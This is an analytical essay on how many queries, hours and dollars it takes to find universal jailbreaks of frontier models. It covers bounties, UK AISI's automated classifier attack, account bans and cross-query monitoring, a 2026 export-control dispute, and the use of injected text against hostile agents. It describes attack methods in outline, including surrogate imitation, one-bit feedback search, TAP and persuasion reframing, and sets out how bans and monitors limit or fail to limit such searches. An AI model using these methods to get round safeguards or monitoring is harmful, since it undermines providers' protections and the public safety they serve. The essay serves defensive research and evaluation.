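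This is a correlation, so Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more similar. They trained one model to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one of the three pairs they tested, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The training may have changed other things too, but this is stronger evidence than the correlation. A searcher who wanted to build a surrogate this way would first have to send the target tens of thousands of queries.

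Researchers found that images designed to jailbreak one model that reads both images and text usually fail on other such models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later explained this by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation of that input.

Suppose one network computes *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is a list of internal numbers for input *x*, and the weights *w* turn those numbers into an output. A second network rotates both the internal numbers and the weights in the same way, so it gives the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both networks equally. If an attacker instead adds *δ* directly to the internal numbers, the output changes by *w* · *δ* in the first network and by *w* · (*Qδ*) in the second, where *Q* is a matrix that describes the rotation.

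For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, and the most effective *δ* of a given size, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is approximately

√(2 / (π*H*)).

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a change to a model's internal numbers than like an ordinary input such as text. To test this on language models, they made "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words. The soft prompts jailbroke the models they were made for but mostly failed on others.

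This account is compatible with Angell and colleagues' findings. Rotating a model's internal numbers doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so the two networks in the example would have a similarity of 1.

Text attacks can transfer to other models, but they often don't. Gupta and colleagues developed a text suffix on two models and tried it on 14 others, where its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The rate tended to be higher on models built from the same underlying language model.

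Transfer can also depend on its direction. Of the prompts that JCB found on Llama-2-7B, which is relatively hard to jailbreak, 66.9% also worked on Vicuna-7B, but only 10.7% of those found on Vicuna-7B worked on Llama-2-7B. A searcher who practises on a weak surrogate may therefore collect many prompts that fail against a stronger target.

### Degrees of universality

Jailbreaks can be more or less universal, depending on what share of requests they get answered, how detailed the answers are, and how many models they work on.

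A jailbreak's success rate can depend heavily on the mix of requests. On Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning enabled, the jailbreak from 2025 succeeded on 34% of the 179 requests overall but on 26 of the 29 about hacking (90%). It would count as universal if the threshold were 75% of requests in any one subject, but not if it were 75% of all requests.

Detail is harder to measure. For each request, Timm and colleagues made a checklist of harmful information that an answer might contain. To count as successful, an answer had to comply, stay on topic and include at least half of the checklist, so it could still have large gaps. They didn't check whether the information was correct. A biologist who reviewed some of the answers that the 2025 jailbreak drew from Gemini and Grok models found that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models had still given extensive,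 usable detail on dangerous topics.

An attacker who wants information can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, so a prompt that works on one model is enough. But a person who has to deal with a particular model gains nothing from a prompt that works only on other models.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show these differences. In the red-teaming exercise for its prototype classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. The result would have been "no universal jailbreak" whether the best attempt got nine answers or none. Willison objected in February 2025 that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have revealed a concerning gap.

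The argument for a strict test of universality is that the most serious harmful projects need many answers from a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies defines universal jailbreaks as those that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with a model. He contrasts them with one-off lapses in which a model says something toxic.

That is a good reason to test for breadth, but it doesn't address Willison's complaint about ignoring partial success, because attackers can combine partial jailbreaks. If three jailbreaks each work on half of all requests and their failures are unrelated, at least one will work on 87.5% of requests (1 − 0.5³). If they all fail on the same requests, three are no better than one. Testers need to record which requests each jailbreak works on to tell these cases apart.

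## How many queries and hours measured attacks have taken

Measured searches for universal jailbreaks have taken from ten minutes of an expert's time to about 800,000 automated queries. Stronger safeguards explain part of that range, and the rest comes from differences in who was searching, what feedback they had, and what the testers counted as a success.

### Anthropic's private programme and public challenge

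Anthropic has run two large human tests of its early Constitutional Classifiers, with different rules and prizes. One was a private bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, and by Anthropic's estimate they spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical, so the result doesn't apply to a system customers could have used.

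The other test was a public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a fully universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the participant supplied parts of the answer.

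Two days into the challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions by any means and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four successful entrants $55,000 in total. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* lists the reward for this public challenge as $15,000, which was the private programme's reward. Anthropic's page and *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which handled the bounties, both give the larger prizes.

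Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week and participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough to count. A criminal would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is far slower.

The numbers are too small to show that the prototype was stronger than the public version, even though only the prototype survived. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). At the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%, so two equally strong systems could easily have given these results.

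### Hundreds of thousands of queries, or 27 hours

Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on four successive designs of the classifiers, with maximum rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. Each bounty had eight target questions. An answer passed if it covered at least half as many points on a checklist as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it produced passing answers to more than five questions.

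The oldest design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies, had 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. The newest had one in 198,000 queries. This may be a large improvement, but one jailbreak is too few to be sure. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns.

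Four of the jailbreaks for the oldest design passed on all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work. The next design, which reads each reply together with its prompt, had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The last two designs had none. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty that ends without a success partly reflects who took part.

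For the oldest design, the query count includes everyone who tried, but the hours include only the people who succeeded. Dividing 695,000 queries by four universal jailbreaks therefore gives about 174,000 queries for each, which is a lot to type in 27 hours. In the campaign against the newest design, participants sent 198,000 queries in about 1,736 hours, or 114 per hour. At that pace, 27 hours would allow about 3,100 queries.

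This conversion is rough, because the pace comes from a different campaign and some participants may have used scripts. Still, it separates two amounts of effort that people often confuse. A company that wants to know how much testing its system can withstand should look at the whole crowd's total. A skilled person deciding whether to start a search would care more about the few thousand queries, although they can't know beforehand whether they will succeed.

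### The best-documented automated search

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack that needs even less feedback than a human red-teamer gets. The search program receives at most one bit of information per query, which is whether the classifier blocked it.

The institute ran the attack in November 2025 on two commercial systems. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against the Constitutional Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against the classifier that screens prompts for GPT-5. The institute then tested the resulting jailbreaks on questions about biological misuse that it had not used in the search.

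| Target | Average score on unseen questions | Best score in 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no attack | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, jailbreak alone | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with basic extra prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

These scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained, so a score of 25.5% doesn't mean the jailbreak worked on a quarter of the questions. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it was the first fully automated black-box attack the company knew of to do so. OpenAI confirmed that it was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human's jailbreak.

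The conditions favored the attackers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the accompanying paper, states that the accounts were exempt from bans and that the repeated blocks would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. The query totals cover only the search against the classifiers, because the institute got past each model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found.

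Most of the effort went into research, which the dollar figures leave out. The 660,000 queries cost $330, or about a twentieth of a cent each, but the attack took months to develop. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it. Sending more queries would not have been enough, because the institute found that random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers.

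A person could hardly have done this search by hand. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge averaged about 81 chats per hour. At that pace, 660,000 queries would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

### What an expert can do in an afternoon

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's red team took to find universal jailbreaks for two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across biological misuse requests. The later system required a new attack and over seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

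Progress was uneven across subjects and companies. Davies, who leads the red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biology but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the longer times mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

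At least for hacking, later models have not taken much longer than a working day to jailbreak. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

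OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Outside experts could still find new ones in hours, which suggests that the search method matters at least as much as the amount of computing.

Time is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it, because an expert's hour can include a lot of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how, when a model refused a request, the team used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The hours also leave out what the experts learned from earlier models.

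The team may also have more than black-box access. OpenAI reports that in its 2025 work with the institute, it provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' written reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so the team could test parts of the system separately.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, one request at a time

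Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how often automated attacks could get Anthropic's 2026 models to answer a single forbidden request. The study began in June with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. The 7,826 requests ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware. Franco didn't test whether any one prompt worked across many requests, so the results don't include a success rate for universal jailbreaks.

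Two of the attacks ran in full on all three models. One was TAP, which ran for at most three rounds of up to 12 new prompts each, for a maximum of 36 per request. The other made a single attempt to persuade the model by reframing the request, for instance as professional research, with no feedback. The table's figures for queries per success include queries used on requests that failed. The TAP figures are upper limits because many searches will have stopped early.

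| Model | TAP: requests answered | TAP: queries per success | Persuasion: requests answered | Persuasion: queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | up to 420 | 3.0% | 33 |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | up to 720 | 0.4% | 237 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | up to 410 | 7.6% | 13 |

An attacker who didn't mind which request succeeded could get an answer from Fable 5.1 about every 13 prompts without learning anything from the failures. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, which could explain part of its apparent weakness.

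The number of queries needed also depends heavily on the subject. TAP succeeded on four of roughly 730 hacking requests to Fable 5, or at most about 6,600 queries per success. Successes came early for all three models. About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, and later rounds added fewer and fewer.

Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts in these two attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. These empty replies explain much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP, because when Franco counted only the prompts that got a reply, TAP's success rates against the two models were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

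These percentages depend on how the judging is done. Franco counted an answer as harmful if at least four of five AI judges agreed that it was. With the two attacks combined, Fable 5's failure rate is 2.7% by that rule, 4.5% if one judge is enough and 0.8% if all five must agree. The June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required a majority of three judges and put the strongest attack's success rate against Opus 4.8 at about 11%, compared with 8.5% under the later four-of-five rule.

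Anthropic said that an external bounty found no universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours before launch, according to HEAL Security. As with the earlier bounties, this is limited evidence, because if jailbreaks turned up once every 330 hours on average, 1,000 hours would still produce none about 5% of the time. Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

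OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Someone picking attacks from that set at random would need an average of about 12 tries to succeed against Astra, up from about 2.4 against Sol. These rates don't measure how long it takes to invent an attack that isn't already in OpenAI's tests.

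### The budgets side by side

Timm and colleagues report the lowest published costs for finding a universal jailbreak. They put the average cost of finding one by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their success rates imply that a search would take about 16 candidate prompts for Grok and 56 for Gemini, with each prompt tested on several requests. The table compares these figures with those from other searches.

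| Target | Date | Feedback available | Queries or hours | Money | Breadth achieved | Special access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Replies, used only for scoring | About 16 candidate prompts per success | $58 per success | More than 75% of requests in one subject | Library of 67 known techniques |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | Replies, used only for scoring | About 56 candidate prompts per success | $278 per success | More than 75% of requests in one subject | Library of 67 known techniques |
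| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | Published February 2025 | Replies | Over 3,000 hours by 183 people | Up to $15,000 offered | No jailbreak for all 10 questions | Private bounty |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public challenge | February 2025 | Replies and automatic grades | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | $55,000 paid | One jailbreak for all 8 questions | Classifiers left unchanged |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, separate prompt and reply classifiers | Published January 2026 | Replies | 695,000 queries; 27 hours per successful search | Up to $25,000–$35,000 offered | Four jailbreaks for all 8 questions | Bounty access |
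| Claude Opus 4, classifier reading both together | Published January 2026 | Replies | 226,000 queries; 100 hours for the successful search | Up to $25,000–$35,000 offered | One jailbreak for all 8 questions | Bounty access |
| Claude Opus 4, two-stage classifiers | Published January 2026 | Replies | 569,000 queries | Up to $35,000 offered | Five jailbreaks for 6 or 7 questions | Bounty access, sample questions and checklists |
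| Claude Sonnet 4.5, newest classifiers | Published January 2026 | Replies | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | Up to $35,000 offered | One jailbreak for 6 or 7 questions | Bounty access, sample questions and checklists |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, automated attack | November 2025 | Blocked or not | 660,000 queries | $330 in query costs | 25.5% average score on unseen questions, 68% with extra prompting | No bans; human-found jailbreak for refusals |
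| GPT-5 input classifier, automated attack | November 2025 | Blocked or not | 800,000 queries | $210 in query costs | 75.6% average score on unseen questions | No bans; human-found jailbreak for refusals |
| Two unnamed leading systems | 2024–2025 | At least replies | 10 minutes; over 7 hours | Not given | Universal for biological misuse | Government partnership with developers |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | At least replies | 6 hours | Not given | All hacking requests supplied | Government partnership with developer |
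| Claude Fable 5, TAP | 2026 | Replies | Up to 36 queries per request | Not given | 5% of requests, each with its own prompt | None |

The money column mixes three kinds of figure. The $58 is an expected cost that includes failed candidates, the $330 is a bill for queries, and the bounties are what a company was willing to pay for a success. Neither the $330 nor the bounties include wages. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, the public challenge's 3,700 hours would have cost $185,000, more than three times the prizes.

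The share of questions a jailbreak must answer varies just as much. Timm and colleagues' test requires more than 75%, while Anthropic's public challenge required all eight, so a jailbreak that answers seven of eight questions would pass the first and fail the second. The tests also differ in how detailed an answer must be. In Sharma and colleagues' original tests, an AI grader checked whether an answer covered a minimum number of topics, so an incomplete answer could pass. UK AISI reports average scores, with no cut-off for success.

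UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, but Timm and colleagues found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's experts could adapt to what they saw, while Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. OpenAI had also patched the reported attacks by the time the model was public. The two results can therefore both be right, and neither gives a single figure for how much effort it takes to break the model.

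A few queries can be enough against weak safeguards. TAP averaged 16 to 29 queries per request against three versions of GPT-4, and a jailbreak copied from social media worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any search. The best-documented automated attack on strong classifiers took hundreds of thousands of queries. Skilled people have beaten similar defences in 27 to 100 hours, perhaps with 3,000 to 11,000 queries each, but they could read the replies and had permission to keep trying.

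## How bans, monitoring and patches limit the search on a live service

When an attacker uses an ordinary account, the company that runs the model can limit the attacker's query rate, close the account, look for suspicious patterns across many queries, and retrain its safeguards on attacks it has seen. These measures can stop a long search even if the company often misjudges single queries.

### A search of 660,000 queries on an ordinary account

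UK AISI's automated attack on the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 660,000 queries. If the provider allowed one query a minute, or 1,440 a day, that many queries would take about 458 days. If the provider also flagged each query the classifier blocked and banned an account after 50 flags, how long an account lasted would depend on how often the classifier blocked its queries.

| Share of queries blocked | Queries before the ban | Time at one query a minute |
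|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10% | 500 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1% | 5,000 | 3.5 days |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 35 days |

In every row, the ban comes long before the search could finish. The searcher can't avoid blocks altogether, because this kind of attack uses them as part of its feedback. UK AISI designed its program to look for inputs on which some versions of the attack get past the classifier and others don't, since only those inputs show which version is better. Some queries therefore had to fail, so the institute needed accounts exempt from bans.

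The example's limit of 50 flags is invented, and its rate of one query a minute is probably far slower than the real attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* gives 6–7 November 2025 as the dates for the GPT-5 classifier that the institute attacked. If all 800,000 queries were sent in those two days, the average was about 280 a minute, and at that rate 660,000 queries would take less than two days. A provider could hardly limit every customer to one query a minute, because some customers run products that send queries for thousands of users. The ban therefore matters more in practice than the rate limit.

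An attacker may also use more than one account. If the provider banned each one after 100 queries, the full search would use up 6,600 accounts, so bans would remain mostly effective if the provider could recognise accounts belonging to the same person.

Some searches are also much shorter. Against a simple classifier that the institute built from a small OpenAI model, the same attack took 25,000 to 30,000 queries, or about three weeks at one a minute. A searcher who develops a jailbreak on a surrogate model sends most of their queries where the target's provider can't see them.

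Some innocent customers also fit the last row of the table. A developer who sends one harmless query a minute, with one in a thousand wrongly blocked by the classifier, would reach 50 flags in about five weeks. Counting flags per day avoids this problem, because the developer averages between one and two a day, while a searcher who sends queries at the same rate and has half of them blocked gets 720.

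### Judging many queries together

A provider can also detect a searcher by combining evidence from queries that are hard to judge one at a time. Suppose a warning signal appears on 30% of a searcher's queries and 5% of everyone else's. Blocking every query that shows the signal would miss 70% of the searcher's queries and wrongly stop 5% of ordinary ones. The provider could instead wait for 100 queries from each account and act if the signal has appeared at least 15 times. If the queries are independent, this rule catches the searcher more than 99.9% of the time and wrongly catches about 0.014% of ordinary accounts.

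Even that small error rate matters on a large service. With a million ordinary accounts and 100 searchers, the provider would catch nearly all the searchers, along with about 140 innocent customers. Real queries also aren't independent. A biologist or a security engineer may set off the signal all day in the course of their work, and waiting for more queries only makes them look more suspicious.

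Defenders of image classifiers had faced a similar problem. The Boundary Attack (Brendel et al., 2018) starts with an image that already fools the classifier and moves it towards the original picture in small random steps, keeping only those that still fool the classifier. Because this produces a long run of nearly identical images, researchers built detectors that stored recent queries and raised an alarm when too many were alike. Others later designed attacks that evaded these detectors.

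UK AISI's text attack leaves similar traces, because it tests slightly different prefixes on partly scrambled copies of the same harmful request. The institute recommends monitoring that combines traffic across interactions, because it expects the attack to be hard to stop with better classifiers alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have reproduced the attack with the institute's help and developed measures against it.

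Anthropic combines its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 with access controls and "offline monitoring", which examines use after the fact. The company also requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can research jailbreaks, although it acknowledges that this policy strains its relations with customers. At one query a minute, 30 days of records would hold 43,200 queries from a single searcher. OpenAI also takes action against individual accounts. Neither the institute's account of its attack nor Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 give detection or false-alarm rates for monitoring across queries, so it is hard to judge how well this works.

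### The Claude Fable 5 affair

This kind of monitoring is less useful against a technique that takes very little searching and looks like ordinary work. A dispute over such a technique took Anthropic's newest models offline for more than two weeks in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

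At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script queried Fable about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, and several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

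Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the researchers' report after Anthropic shared it with her privately. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied with requests to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

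Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. A script that checks whether a repair works may have to trigger the original flaw, so a defender's test can also serve as an attacker's demonstration. She predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time, so its case is known mostly from officials' remarks and press reports. The Commerce Department's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to HEAL Security. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, argued that getting past Fable's protections could expose the cyberattack abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had described as a cyber weapon in need of regulation. Coinlive reports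 that Sacks therefore thought Anthropic should fix the problem. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

The concern was reasonable. The two models are the same underneath, so Fable's safeguards were what kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic says exceed those of all but the most skilled human security experts. Within three days of launch, the government knew of a report from a major technology company that showed a way around some of those safeguards.

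The evidence that has since become public does not justify so strong a response. If other models already on sale could do the same things, removing Fable did little to stop anyone from doing them. But Anthropic's comparison used known or simple vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether the technique would also have let Fable find difficult ones that no other model could. The government might have wanted to know that before allowing access to continue, although this doesn't explain why the order had to take effect immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

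Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

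A block rate of "over 99%" can describe quite different levels of protection. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, the attacker's chance is about 5%. A ban after 50 flags would hold an attacker close to those odds on each account, so the classifier and the ban work better together than either does alone. Anthropic also says that in the few cases where an attempt gets through, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

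Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier wrongly blocks routine coding and debugging more often. Moussouris was therefore right that the fix would hinder defenders, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique. In a later post, she still complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

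- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

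Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic says other models could do everything Fable did in the Amazon report. If so, the jailbreak in that report would presumably be CJS-0 too. Someone who doubted Anthropic's account would dispute the capability score, so a shared scale would have narrowed the argument in June but not settled it.

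The effort needed to search affects two of the criteria. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low on ease of weaponization, and one that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on discoverability. A technique that many people would find by chance gets the top score for discoverability, even if nobody has published it.

As of 28 November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. It covers only hacking, with no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other companies to join. They complain that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down what they find. Publishing the criteria answers part of that complaint, but a company could still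 grade jailbreaks of its own models.

### How long a reported jailbreak stays useful

Anthropic announced its fix 18 days after the export order. That may be unusually fast, because the problem had the government's attention and the model was offline for nearly all of that time. When Anthropic later revised Fable's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, the work took several weeks. The company rewrote the rules that define allowed and forbidden content, consulted experts, produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

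A classifier that changes every few weeks also makes a slow search harder. Someone who sent one query a minute from the day Fable launched would have made about 30,000 queries by the time Anthropic announced the replacement classifier three weeks later, less than 5% of the 660,000 in the example. Some of what they had learned might not apply to the new classifier.

A patch also leaves an attacker less time to benefit from a successful search. Suppose a jailbreak takes 10,000 queries to find and the attacker uses it ten times a day. If the provider patches it after 18 days, the attacker gets 180 uses, which works out to about 56 search queries per use. If it lasts 1,000 days, the figure falls to one.

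Fixing one jailbreak may do little to stop the method that produced it. UK AISI told the two companies about its automated attack at least six weeks before publication, and it describes the attack as a general method that no single patch can remove. The institute's success in every round of GPT-5.6 testing also suggests that individual fixes have limited effect. When Sharma and colleagues introduced Anthropic's classifiers, they expected further testing to reveal vulnerabilities and recommended combining the classifiers with rapid patching and monitoring for new jailbreaks.

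Companies and outside researchers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable classifier is some evidence that a company can block one known technique within weeks, although blocking a whole class without stopping too many harmless requests may be harder.

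Jailbreaks can stay useful for much longer when nobody at the company reads reports of them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. Where Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta have programmes for reporting security flaws, they exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. That company might keep selling a model with a flaw that its competitor has fixed.

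After the export controls ended, Anthropic opened a separate programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin deploying initial protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

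Fewer published jailbreaks seem to work on each new model. 0DIN, a company that tests AI systems against a catalogue of known attacks, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 testing short, so 11 is a minimum and the true fall may be smaller.

The disputed jailbreak from Fable 5's first days came from someone known as Pliny the Liberator. 0DIN blames the export order on that jailbreak, whereas Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon report. In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the details. The claim has not been demonstrated, because outsiders can't test how many requests the method works on or how detailed the answers are. If the method works, keeping it private could keep it useful for longer, because a provider can't retrain its classifiers on the prompt unless it finds the prompt in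 its own records of what Pliny sent.

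## Why brief contact with a hostile AI system rules out this kind of search

The red teams, bounty hunters and academics who have searched for jailbreaks all chose which model to attack and started the conversation. An organisation under attack from an AI agent did neither, but it can still send the agent text, because the agent has to read files, error messages and the output of its own commands, and the defender controls many of these. Each time the agent reads something the defender wrote, the defender has in effect made a query, and the agent's next action is the feedback.

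### Stopping the agent, misleading it or taking it over

A defender might want the agent to stop, to waste its time on something false, or to drop its instructions and follow the defender's.

A hostile AI system is probably easiest to stop when it is an aligned model that a person is misusing. The model's training already gives it a reason to stop, and the person had to get round that training, perhaps by claiming to have permission for the work. The defender wants to trigger the model's refusals, which is the opposite of a jailbreak. Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that the security company Tracebit has had some success in tests with text meant to do this. A system with harmful aims of its own may have no useful refusals to trigger, so the defender would have to override those aims or convince the system that stopping serves them.

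A defender can mislead an agent without a jailbreak, because deception doesn't require changing the agent's aims or overcoming its refusals. A file that looks like a list of passwords can waste the time of an agent that is looking for passwords, whether the model is malicious or being misused. The defender does need a fair idea of what the agent is after.

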